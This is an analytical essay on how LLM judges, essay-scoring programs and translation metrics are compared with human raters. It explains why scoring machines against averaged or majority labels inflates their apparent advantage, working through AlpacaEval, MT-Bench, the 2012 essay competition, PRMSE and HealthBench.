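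The judge's lead depends on how divided people are. If a share p of them prefers the popular answer, the judge's lead when scored against one random person's choice is (2p − 1)(1 − p). This is zero when people split evenly or all agree, and it peaks at 12.5 points when p is 75%.

### Four votes per pair

AlpacaEval, a chatbot leaderboard released in 2023, used a GPT-4 judge that the project had checked against human votes. For each of about 650 instructions, four crowdworkers voted between two answers. To score people, the project held out one vote, took the majority of the other three as the averaged label, and checked whether the held-out vote matched it. It repeated this for all four votes and averaged the results. It scored automatic judges with the same computation.

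| Judge | Agreement with the majority of three | Bias | Variance | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the project's prompt | 69.2% | 28.4 | 14.6 | 68% |
| One person | 65.7% | 0 | 34.3 | 64% |
| Claude | 65.3% | 32.4 | 18.5 | 66% |
| Always the longer answer | 62.2% | 37.8 | 0 | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 57.3% | 39.4 | 34.1 | 59% |

The project's documentation describes the GPT-4 judge as better than humans on agreement, price and speed. The comparison of agreement is fair in one important way, because people and judges are both scored against the majority vote of three people, and no one's own vote counts toward the majority they are scored against. If the project had instead compared people with one another, and every pair of answers had been equally divisive, human agreement would have been about 61%. GPT-4's lead would then have looked like 8 points instead of 3.5.

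The judge keeps its advantage in noise, which the last columns help to show. Bias here is the percentage of pairs on which a judge's most common choice out of four differs from the people's majority. Variance is the percentage of single choices that differ from the majority of the judge's other three. (Neither is the statistical quantity of the same name.)

People have a bias of 0 by definition, because their own majority is the standard. Their variance is the 34.3% of votes that disagreed with the majority. Those votes come from four different people, so the variance includes differences in taste as well as mistakes. GPT-4's variance of 14.6 comes from asking one model four times with the answers in random order. A person who voted four times on the same pair would probably have a variance well below 34.3.

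GPT-4 mostly repeats its errors, so taking its most common choice out of four would raise its agreement only from 69.2% to about 71.6%, which is 100% minus its bias.

Randomly reversing one in eleven of the judge's choices would erase its lead over people, and reversing one in four would cut its agreement to about 60%, even though its underlying preferences would be the same. AlpacaFarm, AlpacaEval's predecessor, added noise so that its simulated raters would vary as people do. AlpacaEval removed the noise because it isn't desirable in an evaluation. That was sensible, but it also helped the judge beat a single person. Chance may also have contributed to the 3.5-point lead, which has a standard error of nearly 2 points by a rough calculation.

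### What the MT-Bench figures compare

A better-known result comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which became a standard reference for the claim that GPT-4 agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers.

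Its main figures measure agreement between individual judges, not agreement with a majority vote. Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen individuals, one from each type of judge, make the same choice on a random question. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with a random person 85% of the time, and two random people agreed 81% of the time. Both figures use one person as the reference, as in the first row of the 70–30 table, so the comparison is fair, but a judge with little noise still has an advantage.

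Zheng and colleagues noticed part of this problem. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, while a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people. Their appendix therefore adds the majority vote as another reference.

| Votes counted | GPT-4 and one person | Two people | GPT-4 and the majority | One person and the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, without ties | 85% | 81% | 85% | 90% |
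| First turn, with ties | 66% | 63% | 67% | 81% |
| Second turn, without ties | 85% | 82% | 85% | 91% |
| Second turn, with ties | 66% | 67% | 68% | 83% |

The last column is not a fair human score, though it seems to show people beating GPT-4 comfortably. The appendix doesn't mention removing a person's own vote from the majority, and it uses this figure as an upper bound on how often GPT-4 could agree with people. Counting that vote makes sense for an upper bound, since no single answer can match more of a pair's voters than the majority's answer does. GPT-4's 85% therefore lies between one person's score (81%) and the highest score possible for any judge (about 90%).

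Switching to the majority barely changed GPT-4's score, probably because many pairs had only one or two votes. With one vote, the majority is that vote. With two, the paper's scoring gives half credit for a split, which on average produces the same score as comparing against a single vote.

The figures without ties also leave out many hard cases. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and if its choice changed, the team counted a tie. Excluding ties therefore removes those pairs. With ties included, GPT-4 led by 3 points on the first turn and trailed by 1 point on the second.

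The team also showed people GPT-4's reasoning when they had voted differently from it. People found the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the original votes may have been slips that GPT-4 caught. But the team didn't show people equally fluent arguments against the votes GPT-4 agreed with, so we can't tell whether the reasoning corrected people or only persuaded them.

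### Sorting pairs by how much people disagree

An overall agreement figure can hide where a judge does badly. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) took MT-Bench comparisons with at least three votes and separated those on which people agreed from those on which they didn't. When people disagreed, GPT-4 often appeared to match the majority better than people matched one another. For example, on 21 contested comparisons between Claude and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 matched the majority 76% of the time, while people agreed with one another 67% of the time.

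Part of that advantage comes from the sorting. When the four raters in AlpacaEval split two against two, two of the other three favor the opposite answer whichever rater the project holds out, so all four people score 0%, while a coin flip scores 50%. This doesn't distort the overall average, because people also score 100% on every unanimous pair, but it makes any comparison on contested pairs alone unfair to people.

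*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect by putting a held-out person in the judge's place. The study used ratings of code-related text instead of paired answers, but the logic is the same. On contested code summaries, the held-out person reproduced GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage in judging content. Across all items, the best judges from the three original studies scored below a person scored against a similar pooled label. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better.

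The unanimous comparisons are more informative about the judge, although people score 100% on them by definition. Across the three pairs of chatbots that Elangovan and colleagues highlight, GPT-4 agreed with the people on about 40 of 51 unanimous comparisons. It therefore disagreed about one time in five, and a few stray votes can't explain much of that.

### Recent judges and reward models

Later studies use several different references, so their percentages are hard to compare.

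*GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on professional tasks such as legal and financial work, measures agreement between individual graders. Its automated grader agreed with an expert about 66% of the time on which piece of work was better, while two experts agreed about 71% of the time. A grader with little noise should have an advantage in this comparison, so the 5-point gap suggests the automated grader misses things experts notice. One expert is also a realistic alternative to the automated grader, because a single review took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86.

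*MKA* (2026) applies the same measure to pass-or-fail verdicts on professional tasks. Three people were unanimous on 99.7% of the criteria, so there was almost no human noise for an automated grader to avoid. The grader agreed with people 96.2% of the time, while people agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. The grader therefore disagreed with a person about 19 times as often as another person did.

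Two other studies score judges against the majority vote of three people. In *BlenderWorld* (2026), the best judge of 3D models agreed with the majority on 83% of 147 pairs, after the team dropped three pairs on which the reviewers gave three different answers (A, B and a tie). In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains AI caregivers, the judge agreed with the majority on 81.3% of 400 pairs. Neither percentage would show that a judge was better than a person unless people were scored against the same kind of majority.

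For reward models, the reference labels may come from a machine. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) has 1,331 pairs of legal answers with automatic, rubric-guided labels. In a check of 5% of them (about 67 pairs), people agreed with the labels about 80% of the time, and with one another equally often. This is decent evidence that the labels are about as good as one more person's vote, though the sample is small. A reward model that matched 90% of the labels would agree with them more often than people do, but it might only have learned the quirks of the system that produced them.

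A high score can reflect a bias that a reward model shares with the labeler, even when no human raters are involved. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) criticizes RewardBench, an older test of reward models, because GPT-4 decided which answers counted as correct for some of its hard prompts. This favored reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

### When the majority is the right target

A developer who wants to know which of two chatbots the public would prefer has good reason to want a judge that predicts the majority, because one person's vote is a poor guide to what most people prefer. A judge that gives nearly the same answer every time also makes results easier to reproduce. The GPT-4 judge was cheaper too, costing AlpacaEval $13.60 per thousand comparisons, compared with $300 for crowdworkers.

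Predicting the majority distorts the size of a win. If 70% of people prefer one chatbot's answer on every question, a judge that always picks the more popular answer will report a win rate of 100%. The ranking is right, but the margin is too large. AlpacaEval later replaced its judge's binary choices with the probability the judge assigned to each answer, which can reduce this distortion if the probabilities resemble the real split.

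According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward model predicts the probability that an answer will be preferred. A majority label records a 70–30 split and a 99–1 split as the same win, so training on that label can't teach the reward model which preference was stronger. Individual votes preserve the difference if there are enough of them.

Inflated wins are also hard to distinguish from favoritism. In the MT-Bench comparisons with at least three votes, people preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's 53% of the time, while GPT-4 as a judge preferred its own 74% of the time. GPT-4 may have favored its own style, or it may have turned slight preferences into consistent wins. With only 38 comparisons, some of the difference could also be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, but they couldn't tell whether this was self-preference.

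The majority label is the wrong target for a product that adapts to one user. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) instead tries to predict each evaluator's choices from examples of that person's earlier judgments. One of its baselines predicts the majority label of the three people who judged an item. Those three apparently include the evaluator, which would make this baseline harder to beat than the majority label of other people.

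A developer who wants the majority's view still has to decide which group's majority to use. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of two panels. The model's ratings correlated at 0.55 on average with the mean of three experts and at 0.04 with the mean of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. The experts' mean predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did. Good agreement within a panel therefore doesn't show that the panel is measuring what the developer cares about.

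### A shared taste for length

Averaging cancels individual quirks but keeps the tastes that most raters share. In AlpacaEval, the rule "always pick the longer answer" agreed with the majority 62.2% of the time, although it ignores what the answers say. A person scored 3.5 points higher than the rule, GPT-4 scored 3.5 points higher than the person, and ChatGPT scored lower than the rule. The rule has no noise, and it matches the crowdworkers' preference for longer answers, which they chose in 64% of pairs with a clear difference in length.

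Agreement on single pairs was also weak evidence of how well the rule could rank chatbots. The rule's ranking of nine models had a correlation of only 0.27 with the ranking from human votes. ChatGPT's ranking had a correlation of 0.72, though ChatGPT agreed with people on fewer individual pairs. Nine models are too few for precise estimates, but the gap is large.

The project suspects that the preference for longer answers comes more from its annotation process than from people in general, and says its 16 crowdworkers tended to favor style over factual accuracy. If so, more votes would make the problem worse. Suppose the longer of two answers contains an error, and 60% of hurried raters prefer it anyway. A judge that notices the error and picks the shorter answer agrees with a single rater 40% of the time, with the majority of three raters 35% of the time, and with the majority of a very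 large panel almost never.

Developers can exploit a judge's preference for longer answers. In the second version of AlpacaEval, telling the baseline model to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50% to 64%, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 23%. The project then used a statistical model to estimate what the judge would have preferred if the answers had been equally long. This raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. The correction removes only the effect of length, and the users' votes may also be biased.

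Newer judges may have different preferences. *DSArena* (2026) compared people's votes on data-science agents with the choices of GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Each judge agreed with the votes 66% to 67% of the time. People favored the wordier report slightly more than the judges did. The judges more often favored agents that made more tool calls (67.9% against 60.6% for people) and produced more files (71.7% against 64.9%). The judges' rankings of the agents correlated only weakly to moderately with the people's ranking, so the disagreements didn't fully cancel out.

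Researchers can test for a shared bias by building pairs in which they know the better answer. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude each preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. This test is better evidence of GPT-4's resistance to padding than its agreement with voters, who may also have liked long answers.

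Some benchmarks avoid human votes for the same reason. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests reward models on 16,038 pairs with human preferences and on JudgeBench, whose 620 pairs have labels based on correctness. In 2025 the best reward model reached only 64.3% on JudgeBench, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, although the best ones already exceeded 95% on the original RewardBench.

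## Essay grading

In 2012, a widely reported study found that commercial programs scored school essays about as accurately as trained raters. However, the study compared the programs with a score built from two raters, while it compared the raters with each other. This difference caused a public dispute about a decade before anyone used GPT-4 as a judge.

### The 2012 competition

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation sponsored a competition, the Automated Student Assessment Prize, to test software on essays from US state exams. Two raters had scored each of about 22,000 essays, written in response to eight prompts. Nine companies, including the Educational Testing Service (ETS) and Pearson, used some of the essays to develop scoring programs and then predicted the scores of 4,343 others.

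Mark Shermis, an education dean at the University of Akron, and the data scientist Ben Hamner presented the results that April. They concluded that software could produce scores similar to people's, and the university added in its press release that in some cases the software was more reliable. Two groups of states were planning new exams at the time. According to Inside Higher Ed, one had hoped in 2010 to have machines grade all the writing, but by 2013 it planned to have people score 40% of the writing section.

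The best-known objection came from Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), a reprint of a 2013 article, he points out that the human figure was the agreement between the two raters, while a program's figure was its agreement with the resolved score, the official score the state derived from the raters' scores.

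The states resolved the two raters' scores in different ways. For prompts 1, 7 and 8 they added the two scores, though a third rater settled about 18% of the scores on prompt 8. For prompt 2, which had separate scores for content and grammar, the resolved score was the first rater's. For prompts 3 to 6 it was the higher of the two scores. The competition's documents don't include this rule for prompts 3 and 4, but Perelman found the pattern in the training data.

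Perelman compares the higher-score rule to an unfair hiring test. Two people apply to score essays. The company checks the first applicant against one existing rater, but tells the second that it will check against the higher of two raters' scores. The second applicant rounds up whenever in doubt, looks more reliable and gets the job.

The rounding is probably not the main problem, because it only keeps the applicant level with a target that has moved up. The more general advantage comes from combining two ratings, which makes the score less noisy whether they are summed or averaged.

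### One rater, three correlations

Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.70. Under the additive model, one rater's scores correlate at √0.70 = 0.84 with the mean of all raters, and the average of two raters' scores correlates with that mean at √(2 × 0.70 / 1.70) = 0.91. Multiplying these gives 0.76, the correlation between a third, equally good rater's scores and the average of the first two.

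Each of the first two raters has a much higher correlation with that average because it includes the rater's own scores. If each rater's scores have a variance of 1, a rater's covariance with the average is (1 + 0.70)/2 = 0.85. The average's variance is also 0.85, so the correlation is √0.85 = 0.92.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One rater with the other | 0.70 |
| A third rater with the average of the two | 0.76 |
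| A perfect predictor of the mean of all raters with the average of the two | 0.91 |
| One of the two raters with the average of the two | 0.92 |

A machine that scores 0.76 against the average is therefore exactly as good as one rater, although it looks better than a human at 0.70. A machine that scores 0.70 against the average seems to match a human but is equivalent to only about 0.6 of a rater.

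Using 0.92 as the human score would be unfair to the machine, since even a perfect predictor reaches only 0.91. Perelman notes that the competition's raters matched the resolved scores better than the programs did, but accepts that this could be because the raters' own scores had contributed to the resolved scores.

### The competition on equal terms

The same arithmetic can estimate how a third rater would have done in 2012. In the next table, the median program is the middle one of the nine on each set of scores.

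| Prompt | Resolved score | Two raters | Median program with resolved score | Third rater with resolved score (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 2, content | First rater's | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 2, grammar | First rater's | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 3 | Higher | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 4 | Higher | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 5 | Higher | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | Higher | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
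| 7 | Sum | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 8 | Mostly sum | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The estimates for prompts 3 to 6 assume bell-shaped scores. The higher of two such scores has a variance of (1 + ρ)/2 + 0.18(1 − ρ), slightly more than the variance of their average. The bell-shaped assumption is rough for scales with only four or five levels. But the model also predicts how closely the raters matched resolved scores that included their own, to within 0.03 of the figures Shermis and Hamner reported.

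The typical program was a little worse than a person at grading essays. The published comparison gives both 0.75, but a third rater would have averaged about 0.78. In that comparison, the programs led on five of the nine sets of scores. On a fair comparison, two of those leads disappear and the other three shrink to 0.02 or 0.03.

Prompt 2 needs no estimate, because the second rater and the programs were all compared with the same reference, the first rater's scores. The second rater correlated with the first at 0.80 for content and 0.76 for grammar, while the best of the nine programs reached 0.74 and 0.71. (One of Perelman's tables gives 0.73 instead of 0.80, which looks like a misprint.) This is the clearest evidence that people outperformed the programs, though it comes from a single prompt.

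Perelman also points to exact agreement, on which the raters led for most sets of scores. But this comparison favors the raters on prompts 1 and 7. On prompt 1, the two raters gave the same score, from 1 to 6, to 64% of the essays, while the median program matched the sum of their scores, from 2 to 12, on 44%. A third rater whose score was doubled could match the sum only when all three raters agreed, which must happen less than 64% of the time.

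Some of the other criticisms don't concern averaging. Raters marked prompts 3 to 6 for understanding of a text rather than writing ability, and the answers were typically a single paragraph. Shermis and Hamner also reported no significance tests, although nine programs, nine sets of scores and five measures gave 405 chances for a lucky result.

Shermis told Inside Higher Ed that the criticisms mostly didn't make sense. He conceded that he had not run a regression analysis, and said this was a condition of testing the companies' software. The article includes no specific reply from him about resolved scores. Perelman asked both men to consider retracting the study, or at least to answer in print. According to *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN*, a paper critical of machine scoring, Bennett, a researcher at ETS, and Zhang also rejected the claim that the programs had matched human reliability,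 in a 2016 analysis.

### A better human score for newer models

Researchers still test models on the competition's essays. Their usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. It is roughly the correlation r multiplied by a penalty for differences in average and spread:

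weighted kappa ≈ r × 2 × SD₁ × SD₂ / (SD₁² + SD₂² + (mean₁ − mean₂)²)

If both sets of scores have the same mean and standard deviation (SD), there is no penalty.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, shows that the kappa between two raters is too low a standard for a machine scored against their average. Uto calculates the kappa that a third rater would reach (the "human-like ceiling") and the kappa of a perfect predictor of true scores. According to Uto, the official scores for prompts 2 to 6 are the higher or lower of the two ratings, so Uto replaces them with averages to make the formulas apply.

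The next table shows average weighted kappas for the competition's essays and for ELLIPSE, a collection of English learners' essays scored separately on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary.

| Essays | Two raters | Third rater | Perfect predictor | BERT | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 competition | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.752 | 0.817 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.538 | 0.685 |

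On ELLIPSE, BERT scored higher than the agreement between two raters on five of the six traits, but it didn't reach the third rater's level on any of them. A paper that used the usual comparison with two-rater agreement could have reported that BERT outperformed people, when its advantage was entirely due to noise averaging.

The stronger model beat the third rater on all six traits. Its average correlation of 0.717 makes it equivalent to about three raters under the additive model. The comparison isn't exact because the model's developers split the essays into training and test sets differently.

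How a given kappa compares with a human rater's also depends on the essays. A model with a kappa of 0.75 would be slightly worse than a single rater on the competition's essays but much better than one on ELLIPSE.

### Removing rater error from the reference

Researchers in educational measurement have a correction for this, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). It compares a machine with the essays' true scores, which are the shared values of the additive model, instead of with observed scores. The formula is

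PRMSE = 1 − (machine's mean squared error against true scores) / (variance of true scores)

A perfect machine gets 1, one that always predicts the average score gets 0, and one that does worse than that gets a negative value.

Nobody can observe a true score, but Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, explain how to estimate both parts of the fraction from essays with two ratings. If every essay has two, the steps are:

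1. Take the difference between the two scores on each essay, square it, average over the essays and halve the result. The true score cancels out of the difference, so this gives the error variance of one rater.
2. Calculate the variance of the two-rater averages and subtract half the error variance, which is the noise left after averaging two scores. This gives the variance of the true scores.
3. Calculate the machine's mean squared distance from the two-rater averages and again subtract half the error variance. This gives its mean squared error against the true scores.
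4. Divide the third result by the second and subtract from 1.

If two raters' scores correlate at 0.70 and each have a variance of 1, their squared differences average 0.60, so each rater's error variance is 0.30. Averaging the two ratings halves the error variance to 0.15. The averages have a variance of 0.85, so the true scores have a variance of 0.70. If the machine's mean squared distance from the averages is 0.29, its error against the true scores is 0.29 − 0.15 = 0.14, and its proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is 1 − 0.14/0.70 = 0.80. Without the correction, the machine would seem to explain only 66% of the variance.

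Loukina and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated responses with known true scores. They evaluated one simulated machine, which explained 80% of the variance in true scores, against pairs of raters of different quality. The machine's correlation with the two raters' average was 0.69 when the raters correlated with each other at about 0.40, and 0.86 when they correlated at about 0.80. The machine's lead over the raters' correlation with each other fell from about 0.30 to about 0.05, although the machine was the same. Its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82.

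### Comparing PRMSE with a person's score

PRMSE corrects for noise in the reference but not in a person's own scores. In the example above, a rater's error variance is 0.30, so their PRMSE is 1 − 0.30/0.70 = 0.57. Because PRMSE is based on squared error, moving all of that rater's scores 30% of the way toward the overall mean would raise it to 0.70. A machine whose scores are already pulled toward the mean in this way, with a PRMSE of 0.65, would beat the rater's original scores even though its scores contain less information about the essays.

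Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, split the measure into parts that separate the two effects. If r is the machine's correlation with the true scores, then

PRMSE = r² − (difference in means)² / (variance of true scores) − (SD of machine's scores − r × SD of true scores)² / (variance of true scores)

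The first term measures how well the machine distinguishes better essays from worse ones. The other two penalize a wrong average and a wrong spread, which developers can fix afterward by rescaling the scores. Dividing the machine's correlation with a single rater by √ρ gives an estimate of r. A fair comparison on the first term compares the machine's r² with ρ, which is one rater's r².

The last term also explains why PRMSE and weighted kappa peak at different amounts of variation in the machine's scores. Kappa is highest when the machine's scores vary as much as the raters' scores, whereas PRMSE for an imperfect machine is highest when its scores vary less than the true scores.

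Casabianca and colleagues suggest 0.70 as a possible minimum for PRMSE, partly because testing programs often expect raters' scores to correlate at 0.70 or more. They took a question from an English test whose machine scores had a PRMSE of 0.986 and added noise to those scores until the PRMSE fell to 0.46. On the full test, the share of students who got the same performance level as under human scoring fell from 99.3% to 96.8%. On a shortened test, where the question was worth nearly 9% of the marks, the share fell from 98.8% to 90.0%. A machine that scores a large part of an exam therefore needs a higher PRMSE.

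### What the correction needs and assumes

Loukina and colleagues recommend estimating PRMSE with at least 1,000 essays that have two ratings, though 500 might be enough if the raters correlate above 0.65. The remaining essays can have one rating each, because the number of double-scored essays matters, not their percentage. With only 100 double-scored essays and raters who correlated at 0.40, some PRMSE estimates came out around 1.6, although the true value cannot exceed 1.

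Like the additive model, the method assumes that raters' errors are unrelated and average zero. It also assumes they have the same variance for every rater. Testing programs can make this more plausible by assigning essays to raters at random. They also need to choose the double-scored essays at random. If supervisors request a second rating only for difficult essays, the estimate of rater error will probably be too high and the machine will look better than it is. Raters probably disagree more about some essays than others, but Loukina and colleagues did not test what happens when they do.

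A result from ETS suggests that these conditions matter in practice. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test question with a weighted kappa of 0.86 between machine and human but a PRMSE of only 0.25. Under the assumptions behind PRMSE, the two figures can't both be right for the same responses. A machine can't match one rater that closely while being far from the true scores unless it shares some of that rater's errors. The estimate of rater error could also be wrong, so a surprisingly low PRMSE doesn't always mean the machine scored badly.

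### Language models as essay graders

Studies of language-model graders still rely mainly on weighted kappa. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent work, mostly from 2025, in which the best models had kappas of 0.75 to 0.86 on school essays. The usual rule is that a kappa of 0.70 is acceptable and 0.80 is good enough for real use, whatever the quality of the raters.

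Tian and colleagues report both measures for four models from 2025. They gave each model the question, the official scoring guide and sample answers, then asked it to score students' responses from Massachusetts state tests. The table shows weighted kappa followed by PRMSE.

| Model | Mathematics | Science | English, reading | English, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.951 / 0.946 | 0.831 / 0.854 | 0.785 / 0.755 | 0.495 / 0.231 |
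| GPT-5 Mini | 0.874 / 0.815 | not given / 0.726 | 0.564 / 0.295 | 0.393 / 0.201 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.808 / 0.730 | 0.818 / 0.843 | 0.890 / 0.941 | 0.755 / 0.668 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.832 / 0.756 | 0.831 / 0.855 | 0.841 / 0.834 | 0.778 / 0.694 |

Mostly the same models did well on both measures, but the poor results look worse on PRMSE. While GPT-5's kappa of 0.495 for writing suggests moderate agreement with people, its PRMSE of 0.231 means that its squared error was only 23% smaller than a constant predictor's. Some of that error may come from harshness or leniency that rescaling would fix, but the table doesn't separate the parts of PRMSE.

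None of these figures shows that a model beat a person at grading English. If two raters' writing scores correlated at 0.70, for example, one rater's scores could reach a PRMSE of about 0.70 after rescaling, which is close to Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.694. In mathematics, the state's published correlations between raters were 0.95 to 0.97, so there was very little rater noise for a model to avoid. GPT-5's kappa of 0.951 in that subject is strong evidence that it scored about as well as a trained rater.

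The PRMSE values are less certain than reporting them to three decimals implies. Each model scored only 110 to 310 responses per subject, far fewer than the recommended 1,000. The study also describes one official score per response, which is not enough to estimate rater error. That estimate must have come from elsewhere, perhaps the state's published agreement figures.

Cautious grading by language models is also a practical concern. In a 2025 study by Flodén that Tian and colleagues review, ChatGPT 3.5 graded 463 exam answers by master's students and gave more middle grades and fewer extreme ones than teachers did. Grading this way takes top grades away from the best students.

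### When every rater has the same bias

Because PRMSE defines the true score as the raters' long-run average, it can't detect a flaw that all raters share. Suppose every rater overrates long essays. Each rater's scores have a variance of 1, with 0.50 from writing quality, 0.20 from the shared preference for length and 0.30 from individual error, all uncorrelated. Any two raters' scores still correlate at 0.70, because both reflect the quality of the writing and the preference for length.

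| Program | PRMSE | Correlation with the average of two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the raters' long-run average perfectly, including their taste for length | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Measures the quality of the writing perfectly and ignores length | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The second program is the better judge of writing, but it looks hardly better than an ordinary third rater, whose scores would correlate at 0.76 with the same average. Double-scoring doesn't reveal the bias, because the part the raters share cancels out when one rater's score is subtracted from the other's.

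Uto gives a similar warning about ceilings for weighted kappa. If raters share a bias, a machine that predicted the essays' true quality would score below the calculated ceiling.

Researchers need evidence that doesn't come from the same kind of rating to tell the two programs apart. Casabianca and colleagues recommend gathering such evidence when PRMSE is below 0.70, and suggest checking whether the machine's scores correlate with an outside measure of the skill being tested. The example shows that the same check can be necessary even when PRMSE is 1.00.

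## Translation scores, medical answers and sentence similarity

The essay competition measured programs against a score built from two raters, but measured the raters against each other. Researchers also have people and machines grade translations, medical answers and sentence similarity, and some have made fairer comparisons.

### Translation metrics

A translation metric is a program that scores the quality of a translation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) regularly ranks metrics by how well their scores match human ratings, but the rankings don't normally show how well another person's ratings would match. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) added human raters to the rankings for seven test sets from 2020 to 2024.

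Proietti and colleagues used one human rating per translation as the reference, not an average. Several raters shared the work on each test set. Other people's ratings of the same translations served as the human baselines. Proietti and colleagues kept only texts for which they could split the raters into groups with no members in common, so nobody's ratings appeared on both sides of a comparison. This left 145 to 1,065 texts per test set.

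The reference ratings follow a protocol called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Experienced raters mark each error in a translation, along with its type and severity, and the translation loses points for each one. Some of the human baselines also used MQM. Others used simpler protocols, in which raters scored whole translations from 0 to 6 or from 0 to 100, in one case after marking the errors.

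The table shows how often each evaluator ranked two translations of the same text in the same order as the reference, or tied them when the reference did.

| Test set | A leading metric | People using MQM | People using other protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 51.7% | 56.8%, 58.9% | 47.0–49.4% |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 50.7% | 52.8%, 55.7% | 43.9–47.9% |
| 2022 English–German | 59.3% | 55.6%, 61.1% | 46.0% |
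| 2022 English–Chinese | 48.4% | 47.1%, 47.6% | 36.3% |
| 2023 English–German | 62.5% | 46.7%, 57.7%, 58.4% | 46.7–49.7% |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 54.6% | 51.7%, 52.9% | 39.4% |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 69.2% | none | 63.8% |

Human evaluators using MQM beat every metric in 2020, but a leading metric beat them in most of the later test sets. Evaluators using other protocols always trailed the leading metric, so whether metrics beat people depends heavily on which evaluators the researchers chose.

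The reference is a single rating, so averaging out noise can't have widened the metrics' lead. A consistent metric may still benefit from making fewer slips than a person.

Proietti and colleagues also compare how evaluators rank whole translation systems. Slips matter much less on this second measure because each system's score is an average over all its translations. Suppose one system is better than another by 0.2 points on every text, and a rater's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The rater would put the two systems in the right order 53% of the time after one text, but 97% of the time after 681 texts, the number in the 2020 English–German set.

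People look better on this measure. In the 2023 Chinese–English set, the two human MQM baselines scored 95.5% and 95.2%, not significantly higher than the 93.2% scored by a metric called GEMBA-MQM. On single translations, both people had trailed the leading metric. Noise could explain part of that change. Proietti and colleagues suggest it also happens because the first measure favors evaluators who score on a continuous scale, while people choose from fixed levels.

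They also give several reasons not to conclude that metrics have reached human parity:

- Some of the ratings may be poor. In the 2023 English–German set, most human baselines were statistically level with simple metrics such as BLEU, which counts matching strings of words. That set had only 145 texts, though.
- The translations may be too easy to tell apart. In 2024, a metric that judges only fluency was level with the human baseline at ranking systems and beat it on single translations.
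- A metric may match the habits of the raters who set the reference without being a better judge.

The 2023 English–German results fit the last explanation. Two MQM baselines from the same rating campaign as the reference scored 57.7% and 58.4%, but an MQM baseline from a separate campaign scored 46.7%. Both campaigns officially used the same protocol, so the difference probably came from the raters or how they applied it.

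Proietti and colleagues suggest collecting several ratings per translation and forming a consensus. The consensus would average out some of the raters' noise, so researchers should then report a small panel's score as well as a single person's.

### HealthBench and its physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests chatbots on health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for good answers, and GPT-4.1 grades whether an answer meets each one. To check the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer and one criterion. Most cases were judged by two physicians, and none by more than five.

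The measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". According to *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), the standard calculation scores a model against each physician's verdict and scores each physician against the other physicians on the same case. It doesn't merge the verdicts into a majority label.

| Grader | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.709 |
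| Gemma 4 31B | 0.698 |
| Physicians | 0.672 |

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites the figure for GPT-4.1, and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues calculated the other two. Both models score slightly higher than the physicians. The 0.672 is one score for all the physicians together, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 beats the median physician.

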